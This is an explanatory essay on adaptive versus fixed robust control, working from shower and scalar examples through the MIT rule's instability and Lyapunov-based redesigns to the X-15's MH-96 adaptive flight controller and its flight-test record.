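# Adaptive versus fixed robust control for systems that learn online

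## Feedback control and two ways of handling an unknown system

Control engineering keeps physical systems on target while they run, such as by holding an aircraft level, a ship on course or a furnace at its set temperature. The designer almost never has an exact description of the system, and any description goes out of date as the system ages, heats up or changes speed. Engineers have argued since the 1950s over how to handle this. Some prefer a robust controller, whose fixed settings the designer chooses in advance to work for every plausible version of the system. Others prefer an adaptive controller, which changes its own settings during operation in response to its measurements.

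The argument over adaptive and fixed control began with autopilots. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that high-performance aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant settings risked being limited to a small part of that range. The argument has since spread to robots and language models that keep learning after release. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) point out in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that classical adaptive controllers and modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have much the same aim. Both start with a rule for acting, collect data and refine the rule, often while the system is running.

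### Gain and lag in a shower

Adjusting a shower's temperature is an example of feedback control. The tap, pipe and water are the *plant*, the engineering term for the physical system under control. The bather feels the water, compares it with the temperature they want, and sets the tap according to the difference. Using the measured result of one action to help choose the next is called *feedback*. The bather can do this without knowing why the water is cold, because the correction is the same whether somebody opened another tap or the boiler is failing.

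*Loop gain* is how strongly the loop reacts to an error. Suppose the water runs 2 degrees too cold, and the bather turns the tap far enough from its usual position to add half a degree for every degree of error they feel. The loop gain is then 0.5. The leftover error is the original error divided by one plus the loop gain, so the water settles about 1.3 degrees too cold. With a gain of 3 it would settle half a degree too cold, and with a gain of 19, a tenth of a degree. High gain also makes it matter less if the bather misjudges the tap's power. If the tap is only half as powerful as they thought, the gain drops from 19 to 9.5, but the error grows only from 0.1 to 0.19 of a degree.

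The result changes if the water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head and the bather resets the tap every ten seconds. Suppose the gain is 2 and the water is 2 degrees too cold, so the bather sets the tap 4 degrees above its usual position. Ten seconds later the water is 2 degrees too hot, so they set the tap 4 degrees below its usual position, and the next water is 6 degrees too cold. If the tap could turn far enough, the water would then be 10 degrees too hot, then 22 too cold. With a gain of 0.5, the errors are 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.25 degrees, settling at about 1.3. A gain of exactly 1 separates errors that settle from errors that grow, and at that gain the water alternates forever between too cold and the right temperature. The delay therefore rules out the gain of 19 that kept the water within a tenth of a degree.

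Each correction arrives ten seconds late, which is half of the twenty-second cycle from cold to hot and back. Engineers express this delay as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle, and call it *phase lag*. At 180°, the error has reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction adds to the error instead of cancelling it. The same delay hardly matters for slow changes. If the boiler's temperature drifts up and down once an hour, the lag is 1°. A controller can therefore react strongly to slow errors as long as it reacts weakly to quick ones, and practical designs do this.

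The *stability margin* is how much gain or phase lag can be added to a loop before its swings start to grow. The bather with a gain of 0.5 has a gain margin of two, so a tap twice as powerful would use it all up. Designers want such margins because their models leave things out. A designer who modelled the shower only as a chart of tap position against temperature, without the pipe, would conclude that more gain is always better. The pipe is then an example of *unmodelled dynamics*, behaviour of the plant that the designer's model omits, usually a fast lag or a vibration.

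In *Adaptive Control* (1987), the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström made the trade-off precise. He derives that the uncertainty about the plant's phase must stay below 90° at frequencies where the loop gain is high, and that the gain must stay below one where the uncertainty is larger. One of his examples is a plant whose delay lies between a shortest and a longest value. To keep the resulting variation in phase margin under 20°, the loop gain has to fall to one at a frequency no higher than 0.35 divided by the difference between the two delays, in radians per second. For a shower with a delay of between five and ten seconds, that rules out strong correction of any swing quicker than about a minute and a half. Another example is vibration in a lightly damped structure. Around the structure's natural frequency, the phase lag jumps from zero to 180° and the response rises sharply,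 so designers usually cut the gain there with a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies.

### Three options

Lag therefore limits the gain, and so how much uncertainty about the plant a designer can handle by making the controller react strongly. In their *Adaptive Control* lecture slides, Bernhardsson and Åström list three responses.

A *fixed robust controller* has constant parameters that make the loop insensitive to variations in the plant. The designer specifies a set of plants, such as an aircraft at every loading from empty to full, and looks for a single choice of parameters that works for all of them. How large that set can be depends on the lags involved.

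*Gain scheduling* varies the controller's gains according to a rule fixed in advance. The controller measures an operating condition that correlates with changes in the plant, such as air pressure for an aircraft, and looks up the matching gains in a table. It does not check whether those gains work well. If ice on the wings changes how the aircraft responds but not the air pressure, the gains stay the same.

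An *adaptive controller* has an inner loop of ordinary feedback and an outer loop that adjusts the inner loop's parameters based on the plant's measured response. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, which defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

Industry also uses a method between adaptive and fixed control. In what Åström calls auto-tuning, an operator requests a tuning run, the regulator experiments on the plant and computes new constants, and it then runs with those constants fixed. If the regulator also stores each set of constants with the operating condition in which it was tuned, it gradually builds a gain schedule, though a person still decides when to tune.

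### The scalar example

The choice between fixed and adaptive shows up even in a plant with a single moving quantity x and a single unknown number a:

x' = ax + u

Here x is the deviation from the desired value (say, an unwanted rate of roll in an aircraft), x' is how fast x changes, and u is the control action. Without control, x shrinks toward zero if a is negative and grows exponentially if a is positive. With a = 2 and time in seconds, x grows more than sevenfold every second.

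The fixed law u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Putting it into the equation gives x' = −(k − a)x, so the deviation shrinks whenever k is larger than a. A designer who is sure that a never exceeds 5 can choose k = 6. Without such a bound, no choice is safe, because, as Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023) observe in *Funnel control*, nobody can compute a gain guaranteed to exceed an unknown threshold. In this equation, k = 1000 works for every a below 1000, but a real plant has lag. With a = 2 and a delay of a tenth of a second between measurement and action, the loop is stable only for k between 2 and about 14.5.

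The adaptive law replaces the constant k by a quantity K that moves:

u = −Kx, with K' = γx²

The positive constant γ is the *adaptation gain*, which sets how fast K rises. K rises as long as there is any deviation, in either direction, and never falls. Suppose a = 2, γ = 1, K starts at 0 and x starts at 1. At first K is too small and x grows, peaking at about 2.24 when K passes 2. Then x sinks to zero while K levels off at about 4.24. Both figures follow from combining the two equations into x² = 1 + 4K − K². With a = 10 and the other values unchanged, x peaks at about 10 and K ends near 20. The designer did not supply a value of a in either case, but the more unstable plant deviated much further before K was large enough to stabilize it.

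### Why it works for every a

A general argument is needed to prove anything beyond the two worked cases, and it uses a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a number calculated from the state of the system that is never negative, is zero only at the target point, and never increases as the system runs. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl is an example. Friction only removes energy, so the marble can never climb higher than its present energy allows, and we can be certain of that without calculating its path.

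For the adaptive loop, the function is

V = x²/2 + (K − k*)²/(2γ)

where k* is any constant larger than a. Nobody needs to know k*, because it occurs in the proof and nowhere in the controller. The left-hand term measures how far the plant is from its target, and the other how far the gain is from one that would have done the job from the start. Now work out how fast V changes:

- The term x²/2 changes at the rate x · x', which is (a − K)x².
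- The term (K − k*)²/(2γ) changes at the rate (K − k*)K'/γ, which is (K − k*)x².
- In the sum K cancels, leaving V' = −(k* − a)x².

Since k* is larger than a, V falls whenever x is not zero, whatever the value of a. Bernhardsson and Åström teach the method as a recipe in which the designer fixes the form of the controller, writes down how the error evolves, proposes a Lyapunov function, and then chooses the adaptation law to cancel the terms that cannot be evaluated.

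That still does not show that x goes to zero, a gap that Liberzon's *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control* (2013) treats carefully. V never rises, so x and K stay within bounds set by their starting values. But V' is zero at x = 0 for every K, so the textbook theorem proves only boundedness. V also cannot drop below zero, so the integral of x² over all time must be finite. This alone would allow x to keep spiking to the same height forever, provided the spikes narrowed quickly enough. Such spikes would require x' to grow without bound, but x' = (a − K)x is bounded because x and K are. So x goes to zero (the general result is Barbalat's lemma). This argument depends on proving boundedness first. Liberzon mentions a well-known paper by Monopoli that made an error on this point in a stability proof for an adaptive system, after which people spent years trying to establish whether its claim was true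 anyway.

K settles too, because it only rises and is bounded. Its final value need not be a or any other informative value, so the controller finds a gain that works without identifying the plant. In the example, K stopped at 4.24, although any value above 2 would have worked, and a different starting deviation would have led to a different final value.

The same thing happens when the plant has to follow commands, as in an autopilot. The usual method then replaces x with the difference between the plant's response and that of a *reference model*, a simple system that responds the way the designer would like the plant to respond. The Lyapunov argument is almost unchanged. The survey *Adaptive Systems* (2014) includes a simulation of this for a first-order plant, in which the adapted parameters converged to incorrect values but the output still followed the model with little or no error.

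### What the proof rests on

The equation x' = ax + u leaves out disturbances, such as a steady gust, which make K rise just as an unstable plant would. Berger and colleagues construct a bounded disturbance under which K grows without limit even though x tends to zero. This is an example of what engineers call parameter drift.

The model also leaves out lag. With a = 2 and the same tenth-of-a-second delay as before, gains above about 14.5 are unstable. With γ = 100, the adaptive law hardly lets x grow from a starting value of 1, and the formula for the lag-free plant gives a final K of 12.2. For a starting value of 2, it gives 22.1. Since K never decreases, once it exceeds the limit it stays there, and the growing oscillation that follows pushes it higher. Fast adaptation keeps the deviation small but leads to a high final gain, and in this example the size of the initial upset determines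 whether that gain exceeds the stability limit.

The proof also assumes a model with one changing quantity, a constant a, and a control action that pushes in a known direction. If u acted with the opposite sign, a larger K would increase the deviation, which would raise K again. Fixed high gain also fails if the sign is wrong. Åström illustrates this with a plant where a = 0 and the sign of the control action is unknown. Its phase lag is either 90° or 270°, which is far more uncertainty than his 90° rule permits. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the field's general approach as parametric, meaning that the designer treats the form of the equations as known and only the numbers in them as unknown. They report that laws based on Lyapunov functions, despite their proofs, turned out to be inadequate against bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

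Åström concludes that where the standard assumptions hold, a robust high-gain linear controller would do as well as an adaptive one. The scalar example mostly supports this. With no lag, k = 1000 handles any a that an engineer is likely to meet, and the adaptive law's only advantages are that it needs no bound on a and usually stops at a lower gain. Åström still defends adaptation for uncertainties too large for high gain to handle. But lag matters in most of those cases, and the simple proof does not apply when it does. Anyone arguing for an adaptive controller on such a plant needs either a better proof or a good record in tests.

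### What varies and what stays fixed

The plant and the adaptive law form a system of two equations, x' = (a − K)x and K' = γx². The controller's rule never changes, since it always multiplies x by the stored value K and increases K at the rate γx², where γ is constant. Liberzon remarks that such a controller is at first sight no different from any other feedback law with memory, and distinguishes it from robust control by the size of the uncertainty, since a can be any real number, while robust control usually deals with a small, bounded range.

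The rule is nonlinear, however, because K depends on the square of x. Under a linear fixed law, doubling the initial deviation doubles the whole response. Under the adaptive law with a = 2 and γ = 1, doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the peak only from 2.24 to 2.83. The nonlinearity is an advantage here, but it also means that the stability margins engineers calculate for linear loops do not carry over directly, since the loop gain depends on the system's history.

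As Matni and colleagues describe it, the mathematician Richard Bellman took the point about memory further by including a probability distribution over the unknown parameters in the controller's state. Adaptive control then becomes ordinary optimal control of a larger system, in which the best action both steers the plant and excites it enough to reveal its parameters. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable as the number of quantities grows, and the approximations researchers developed to avoid it evolved into modern reinforcement learning.

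Under the fixed law, the gain is constant throughout the flight. Under a schedule, it depends on the current air pressure through a constant table. Under the adaptive law, it depends on every deviation since the controller was switched on, through a constant γ. If γ is zero, K stays at its starting value and the adaptive law becomes the fixed law u = −kx.

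## The MIT rule: the first adaptation law and why it could go unstable

The adaptive law in the scalar example comes with a proof that it works, but engineers designed and flew the first adaptive controllers without such a proof. In lecture slides from 2018, Åström calls the period from 1950 to 1970 "the brave era" and sums up its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!"

### The Air Force's problem

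An elevator deflection that barely moves an aircraft in the thin air at high altitude can move it violently near the ground. Jet engines made this problem worse by widening the range of speeds and heights that one aircraft could reach. In January 1959 the US Air Force held a two-day symposium on "self-adaptive" flight control at the Wright Air Development Center in Ohio. *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (Gregory, 1959) lists presentations by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Honeywell, General Electric and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, among others. In a passage that Åström quotes, Gregory reported the Air Force's complaints that each new flight control system took a great deal of time to develop and that existing systems could not control the aircraft satisfactorily under all operating conditions. A controller that found its own gains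 seemed likely to help with both problems.

People disagreed about what counted as adaptive. The abstract of the proceedings reports the conclusion that flight control systems already in service had a self-adaptive capability. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe many definitions at the time, which differed on what the system adapted, what it adapted in response to, and how fast.

### Moving a parameter downhill

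Philip Whitaker's group at MIT published a concrete proposal in 1958. The controller sends the pilot's command both to the aircraft and to a reference model. The error is the difference between their outputs, e = y − ym, and the adaptive part of the system adjusts the controller's parameters to make it small.

The adjustment is the *MIT rule*. Take half the squared error, e²/2, as the measure of how badly the controller is doing. For any parameter θ, work out which way this quantity slopes as θ changes, and move θ downhill at a speed proportional to the slope:

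θ' = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

The last factor, the *sensitivity derivative*, is the rate at which the error changes with θ, and γ is again the adaptation gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that pattern recognition researchers were using much the same gradient step in the early 1960s to train the forerunners of today's neural networks.

The simplest use of the rule is to find one unknown gain. Greiff, in *Predictive Control*, a computer exercise for students at Lund University, derives it for a plant whose dynamics the designer knows except for a constant multiplier k. The model has the same dynamics with a known multiplier k₀. The controller multiplies the command r by θ, so the ideal setting is θ = k₀/k. Increasing θ by one unit adds to the output whatever the plant produces from r alone, and that is the model's output ym multiplied by k/k₀. The designer doesn't know k/k₀, but it is a positive constant,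 so γ can absorb it. This leaves a law that uses only measurable signals:

θ' = −γ · e · ym

If the plant's output is below the model's and ym is positive, then e is negative and θ rises.

With more parameters, the sensitivity derivatives depend on the unknown plant. In an example from Åström's 2020 lecture, the plant is y' = −y + 0.5u, the controller is u = θ₁r − θ₂y, and the model's output decays at a rate of 2. The exact derivatives contain the controlled plant's decay rate, 1 + 0.5θ₂. The designer replaces this rate with the model's, which is correct only when θ₂ equals its ideal value of 2. Greiff warns that the approximation may be crude when the parameters start far from their ideal values, which is when the aircraft most needs them to adapt.

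Greiff also gives the usual argument that the rule reduces the error. By the chain rule, e²/2 changes at the rate e · (∂e/∂θ) · θ'. Substituting the MIT rule turns this into minus γ times a square, which is never positive. But that calculation includes only the change in e caused by the current movement of θ, which assumes that the plant responds to a new value of θ at once. A real plant takes time to respond, so e also depends on earlier values of θ. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the rule, in hindsight, a partial Lyapunov function, because it includes the error in the output but not the error in the parameter.

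### A command that is too large

The delay matters as soon as the plant has two lags instead of one. Consider the plant

k / (s² + a₁s + a₂)

Here s means taking the rate of change, so the expression is shorthand for y'' + a₁y' + a₂y = kθr. A weight on a damped spring behaves this way, and so, approximately, does an aircraft's nose when the elevator moves. Suppose the pilot holds the command r constant and the model has already settled at a constant output ym. The controller uses the law θ' = −γ · e · ym.

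- Take the rate of change of both sides of the plant's equation. Since r is constant, this gives y''' + a₁y'' + a₂y' = k · r · θ'.
- Replace θ' by −γ(y − ym)ym and collect the terms in y on the left: y''' + a₁y'' + a₂y' + γ·k·r·ym·y = a constant.
- Solutions of such an equation are a constant plus terms proportional to e^(st), where e is here the base of natural logarithms and s is a root of the characteristic equation s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + γ·k·r·ym = 0.

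The output settles if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test, says that this holds exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one:

a₁·a₂ > γ·k·r·ym

If all the constants of the plant and the model are 1, so that ym settles at r, and γ = 0.1, the condition becomes 0.1r² < 1. The loop is then stable for commands below about 3.16 and diverges for larger ones. With a command of 1, an error in θ shrinks by about two thirds every nine seconds. With a command of 3, the output swings, and each swing is about 16 per cent smaller than the last. With a command of 4, the swings nearly double in size every five and a half seconds. Even a controller that starts at the ideal θ, which is 1 here, diverges under a command of 4 after the slightest disturbance.

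The cause is the same as in the shower. At the stability limit the output oscillates at one radian per second. The plant delays a signal of that frequency by 90°, and θ, which accumulates the error over time, adds another 90°. With a total delay of 180°, each correction to θ reaches the output in time to reinforce the error. Doubling the command r quadruples the loop gain of the adaptation, because a given change in θ moves the output more when r is large, and the law moves θ faster when ym is large.

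The size of the command cannot destabilize a fixed linear loop. If θ stays constant, the characteristic equation is s² + a₁s + a₂ = 0, which does not contain the command r. An engineer who tests such a loop with small commands can trust the result for large ones. With the MIT rule, the aircraft would have behaved well in a test flight with commands up to 3, with no sign of the instability at 4.

A plant with a single lag is always stable under this law if the command is constant. But in a 1989 reassessment of the rule, Åström shows that under a sinusoidal command the same plant is stable at some frequencies and unstable at others, in a complicated pattern. It is always stable if γ is small enough.

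### Normalised laws and Parks's redesign

One reply is to divide out the size of the signals. A normalised version of the law is

θ' = −γ · e · ym / (c + ym²)

where c is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the stability condition becomes 0.1r²/(c + r²) < 1, which holds for every command, because the left-hand side never reaches 0.1. But the plant's unknown gain k still multiplies the left-hand side. A plant with more than ten times the expected gain would again diverge under large commands, so the designer needs some bound on k. Normalisation removes the dependence on the command without supplying a general proof.

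The other response was to choose an adaptation law that could be proved stable. *Adaptive Systems* credits Parks with publishing, in 1966, the first model-reference adaptation law based on a Lyapunov function. Annaswamy and Fradkov list work by Grayson in 1963 and by Shackcloth and Butchart in 1965 as part of the same move away from the gradient rule.

For a plant with one lag, y' = −ay + kθr, and a model with the same a, the redesigned law is

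θ' = −γ · e · r

The only change from the MIT rule is that the command r replaces the model's output ym. The Lyapunov function has the same two parts as in the scalar example, one for the output error and one for the parameter error:

V = e²/2 + (kθ − k₀)²/(2kγ)

The first part of V changes at the rate −ae² + (kθ − k₀)·e·r. Under the new law, the second changes at the rate −(kθ − k₀)·e·r. The terms containing the unknown k cancel, leaving V' = −ae². The loop is therefore stable for any γ and any command, including the sinusoidal commands that destabilise the MIT rule.

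However, the new law does not help when applied unchanged to the plant with two lags. When all the constants are 1 and the command is constant, ym equals r, so the two laws are identical and the loop still diverges above 3.16. The proof covers only plants that delay signals by less than 90° at every frequency, a property called *strictly positive real*. The plant with two lags fails this condition because its delay approaches 180° at high frequencies. Greiff calls the condition very restrictive and says that only a handful of systems meet it.

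A designer can also recover the property by using the error's rate of change along with the error. If e + e' replaces e in the redesigned law, the stability condition in the example becomes 1 + 0.1r² > 0.1r², which is true for every command. This requires a clean measurement of how fast the output is changing. The theory for systems without that measurement took much longer to develop. In Åström's timeline, Monopoli's attempt in 1974 followed Parks's work, and Feuer and Morse gave counterexamples in 1978. Several groups published proofs in 1979 and 1980, about two decades after Whitaker's rule. The guarantees still had conditions. As Åström states it, the 1980 theorem by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines requires the designer to know the plant's delay, the sign of its gain and an upper bound on the order of its equations.

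### Adapting slowly

The early engineers had also assumed that parameters would change slowly compared with the plant. Later analysis showed when that assumption is justified. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied slow adaptation under periodic signals. Åström (1989) explains the general technique, called *averaging*. One computes how the plant would respond if θ were fixed, averages the product on the right-hand side of the adaptation law over time, and lets θ change according to that average. For a plant with two states and four unknown parameters, averaging reduces the ten coupled equations of a gradient law to the four for the parameters. The theorems require a small γ, though he reports that the approximation is often good for large values.

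For the example with two lags, the plant settles at y = θr when θ is held still. The averaged law is therefore θ' = −γr²(θ − 1), and θ approaches the correct value of 1 for every command. The exact condition for adaptation to be slow enough is γ < 1/r². A designer who expects commands up to 10 must keep γ below 0.01. With γ near 0.01, a command of 1 corrects an error in θ by about two thirds in 100 seconds. That may be fine for a chemical process, but it would be of little use to an aircraft that climbs or dives through very different air in the same time.

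Averaging also changed the comparison between the MIT rule and its successor, the law derived from stability theory. Åström applied both laws to a plant with two lags, using a model that left out the second, which was sixteen times faster than the first. With a sinusoidal command at 3.9 radians per second, the MIT rule settled at a gain of 1.059 and the other law at 21.5, where the correct value was 1. At 4.1 radians per second, the MIT rule settled at 1.066 and the other law was unstable.

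The reason is that the MIT rule has a stable equilibrium as long as the plant and the model differ by no more than 90° in phase, while the stability-based law requires the plant's own lag to be below 90°. If the model is roughly right, the MIT rule's condition is much easier to meet. The MIT rule also settles at the value that minimizes the mean squared error. So the proof in favour of the stability-based law was valid, but only for a plant that matched its model exactly, an assumption Åström calls contrived.

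In *Critical Review of 30 years of Adaptive Control*, Ydstie (2010) lists the "Fallacy of Slow Adaptation" among his criticisms of the field. He agrees that slow adaptation works in steady state, but objects that it does not address stability during transients, the large temporary swings after an upset. He recommends adapting fast during transients and switching adaptation off when the signals carry too little information. His objection is strong for flight control, because an aircraft is most likely to need new gains during an upset.

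### The X-15 did not use the MIT rule

Ydstie's slides also make the common mistake of calling the MIT rule the adaptive system of the X-15, a 1960s rocket plane. According to Åström, Honeywell supplied the X-15 with a different design, a *self-oscillating adaptive system*, while MIT's model-reference system went on an F-101A fighter, with test flights starting in the summer of 1961.

The two designs are easy to confuse because their developers presented both at the 1959 symposium and both compare the aircraft with a reference model. Whitaker's system used the difference between aircraft and model to adjust the controller's parameters. Honeywell's system, as the company's Schuck explained, fed the difference straight to the servo that moves the control surface, with a gain so high that the aircraft would copy the model however effective the elevator was. An ordinary linear loop would become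 unstable at such a gain, so Honeywell applied full power in one direction or the other and then looked for ways to reduce the resulting oscillation. The part that adapted was a gain changer, which did not follow a gradient, so the limit on command size derived above does not apply to the X-15.

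## The X-15's adaptive control system and its record against the fixed-gain version

North American Aviation built three X-15 rocket planes. Two flew with a fixed-gain damping system, and the third flew from December 1961 with Honeywell's adaptive controller, the MH-96.

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot fired the rocket engine, coasted over the top of the climb and glided down to land, all in about 12 minutes. The *dynamic pressure*, or pressure of the oncoming air, could range from 1,889 pounds per square foot to almost nothing. Near the top of a high flight the control surfaces had almost no effect, so small rocket thrusters took over. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the Air Force had already tried adaptive autopilots on F-94 and F-101 fighters, but those aircraft flew in too narrow a range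 of conditions to show what adaptive control could do.

The system on the other two X-15s was simpler. Gyroscopes measured how fast the aircraft was rotating in pitch (nose up or down), roll and yaw (nose left or right), and servos moved the tail surfaces to oppose the motion. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) describes a switch that let the pilot select different gains in flight, so "fixed" means that the gains stayed the same unless the pilot changed them.

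### How the MH-96 found its gain

In the X-15 with the MH-96, the position of the stick set a rate of rotation, rather than the angle of a control surface as in a conventional aircraft. An electrical signal proportional to the stick's position passed through the reference model, a simple lag with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. If the pilot suddenly asked for a roll of 10 degrees per second, the model's output rose to 6.3 after a third of a second and to 9.5 after a full second. The system amplified the difference between this output and the measured roll rate to drive the tail's servos. It also added *lead*, a response to how fast the error is changing, which offsets part of the lag in the loop. The designers wanted the loop to be three to five times faster than the model.

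How much gain that takes depends on the air. Consider a simplified version of roll control that ignores the aircraft's natural damping. Let p be the roll rate, pm the model's output, L the rolling acceleration produced by one degree of tail deflection, and K the system's gain. The tail deflection is K(pm − p), so

p' = KL(pm − p)

The aircraft closes the gap to the model at a rate that depends only on the product KL, so K has to be large in thin air, where L is small. In dense air the same K would make KL too large for the lags in the servos and hydraulics. If those lags amount to a delay of a tenth of a second, the loop oscillates steadily when KL reaches about 15.7, and the oscillation grows when KL is higher.

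The gain at which steady oscillation starts is the *critical gain*. In this example it is 15.7/L, and a controller can find it without knowing L by raising K until the oscillation begins. If the air thins and L falls to a tenth of its former value, the oscillation dies out and the controller raises K tenfold to restore it. KL is then the same as before, so the pilot gets the same response from the same stick movement. The designers had to know the lags, but these came mostly from the servos and actuators, which engineers could test on the ground.

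In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the gain changer, the part of the X-15's MH-96 controller that adjusted its gain. A filter picked out the band of frequencies in which the servo loop would oscillate, which the designers had placed above the aircraft's natural swinging and below the lowest vibration of its structure. A circuit turned the filtered signal into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference. Motors lowered the gain when the voltage was above the reference and raised it when the voltage was below. The loop thus ran with a gain margin of nearly zero and a small permanent limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a roughly constant size. The MH-96 gave up the usual safety margin for better performance because it was supposed to be measuring the true limit all the time.

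The system also used the gain as a rough indicator of altitude. When the average gain rose above 90 per cent of its maximum, indicating thin air, the system armed the thrusters. When the gain fell below 60 per cent, it disarmed them to save fuel. This let the pilot control both the thrusters and the aerodynamic surfaces with one stick.

Schuler, Chalk and Schelhorn, who were studying a rival General Electric system for the X-15, explained the appeal of adaptive control in *Application and Evaluation of Certain Adaptive Control Techniques in Advanced Flight Vehicles* (1961). Gain scheduling requires extensive data on the aircraft, and designers often don't have enough of it until after flight tests. An adaptive system takes over part of that design work. They also argued that, in theory, a controller designed with complete knowledge of the plant will always beat one that has to measure a response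 before it can correct itself, and warned that adaptation could do harm in a system that did not need it.

### Problems on the ground

Honeywell's design had already flown on an F-101, but engineers found several problems when they connected its electronics to the X-15 simulator. The simulator contained a full-size working copy of the control system, from the stick to the hydraulic actuators.

The X-15's linkages had far more slack than the F-101's. A small servo movement took up the slack without moving the tail, so the loop was open for small signals and no oscillation appeared, however high the gain. This mattered most during descent from high altitude, when the gain started at its maximum and stayed there while the air thickened and the critical gain fell below it. When a disturbance exceeded the slack, the loop closed with far too much gain. The servos moved faster than the tail's actuators,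 which were limited to 26 degrees per second, and the linkages passed the excess movement back to the pilot's stick, making it shake. Engineers fitted flow restrictors to slow the servos to about the actuators' speed, and modified the gain changer to cut the gain before the pilot could notice the shaking.

Sharp stick movements caused the reverse error because they contained enough energy in the filter's band to drive the gain down. At high altitude, a low gain switched off the thrusters when the pilot needed them. The engineers added a second filter and a limiter to reduce the influence of large, slow inputs, and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain.

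Structural vibration caused a harder problem late in development. On a flight with the fixed-gain system, the horizontal tail began to resonate. The MH-96 used much larger gains, so it needed an extremely deep notch filter, and the filter's phase lag at lower frequencies caused limit cycles. To reduce the lag, the engineers had to let more signal through at the structural frequencies, and they found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain. The permitted range of gains therefore depended on how the tail vibrated, even if the critical gain did not depend on knowledge of the aerodynamics.

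The fixed-gain aircraft had milder versions of the same problems. Tremant reports roll limit cycles at high dynamic pressure when the pilot selected high gains, and structural vibrations that the damping system sustained. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's *A Study of Two Proposed Stabilization Techniques* (August 1961) analysed two ways of increasing that system's gain margin, one of them a notch filter.

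The actuators were still limited to 26 degrees per second, so the tail needed about 0.04 seconds to move one degree and nearly 0.4 seconds to move ten. Because the lag grows with the size of the command, a loop that is stable for small commands can be unstable for large ones, as with the MIT rule, though here the cause is mechanical. In the simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command very well, but after a large one it fell well behind the model and slid sideways. The X-15 was especially prone to this because the two halves of its horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. If a pitch command already had both halves moving at full speed, no speed was left for roll.

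### The gain in flight

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961. After seven acceptance flights, nine pilots used it on another 58 flights. One of those flights reached 354,200 feet (108 kilometres), the highest altitude of the program.

For most of that time, the gain changer did not work as its designers had intended. NASA concedes that the system usually did not operate near the critical gain, and Thompson and Welsh call operation away from it the rule rather than the exception. Both accounts explain the causes, but neither gives the time the gain spent on each side of the critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and busy stick movements contain some energy in the filter's band. The circuit could not distinguish this energy from the loop's own oscillation, so it reduced the gain. During re-entry, slack in the linkages kept the gain too high.

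Low gain was rarely a problem because the designers had put fixed-gain channels in parallel with the adaptive ones, mainly as a safeguard against failures, and these kept the gain above a minimum. According to NASA, this minimum gain gave satisfactory emergency performance throughout the flight envelope. This matters for the argument over adaptation because it means the adaptive system contained a fixed-gain system good enough to bring the aircraft home.

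Too much gain was more dangerous. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA prints a recording of one of them, in which the pilot had made a fairly modest pitch command together with some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for the conditions, so even a small input could drive the electronics to their limits. When an amplifier is already at its limit, a small oscillation added to its input does not change its output. The gain changer's filter therefore detected no oscillation in its band, and the gain rose as it would in a stable loop. The servo loop went unstable, the oscillation grew until the tail was moving at full speed, and pitch used up all the control that roll needed.

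This failure undermines the design's premise that the loop is stable when the gain changer detects no oscillation. That premise holds only while the electronics can still transmit an oscillation. Saturation was more likely on the X-15 because Honeywell had added the MH-96 to an existing mechanical control system, so the pilot could command large tail movements through the old linkage regardless of the electronics' limits. NASA reports the same problem on the system's last flight, in November 1967, when the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died.

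### Pilot ratings

Pilots rated the handling of all three aircraft in each phase of flight, from launch to landing. According to NASA, the ratings for the adaptive and fixed-gain systems differed substantially only at low dynamic pressure. This was a disappointing result for the adaptive system, which was meant to give the same response in all flight conditions.

Part of the reason is that pilots did not notice some differences between the two systems. The fixed-gain system's damping ratio, a measure of how quickly a swing dies out, varied with flight conditions but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures, while the MH-96 held it at about 0.5. Each swing is a little over a third as large as the one before it at 0.3, and about a sixth as large at 0.5. Pilots regarded both as *deadbeat*, meaning that the motion stops almost at once. They also did not notice that the MH-96 always gave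 the same response to a given stick movement, because a pilot thinks about what the aircraft should do and adjusts the stick until it does it.

The pilots did notice the change from commanding a tail angle to commanding a rate of rotation. As an ordinary aircraft slows before landing, its nose tends to drop, and the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. The MH-96 held the nose where it was, so the pilot had to push instead, which felt unnatural. X-15 pilots began setting nose-down trim before levelling out so that they would again need to pull back. The system also hid the small jolts that tell a pilot the landing gear or flaps have moved. Thompson and Welsh stress that these complaints concern the rate command and would apply equally to a fixed-gain system that had one.

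The adaptive system had an advantage in re-entry. An aircraft that meets the air slightly out of line starts to swing, and at low dynamic pressure the tail has to move a long way to stop it. With its gain near the maximum, the MH-96 damped most of the swing before the heavy deceleration began. The fixed-gain aircraft usually carried the swing into thicker air, where its frequency changed so quickly that a pilot could easily make it worse by trying to stop it by hand. In the NASA report, a pilot judged the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in re-entry and in the near-vacuum before it, and about equal during the boost and after re-entry.

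### What the comparison proves

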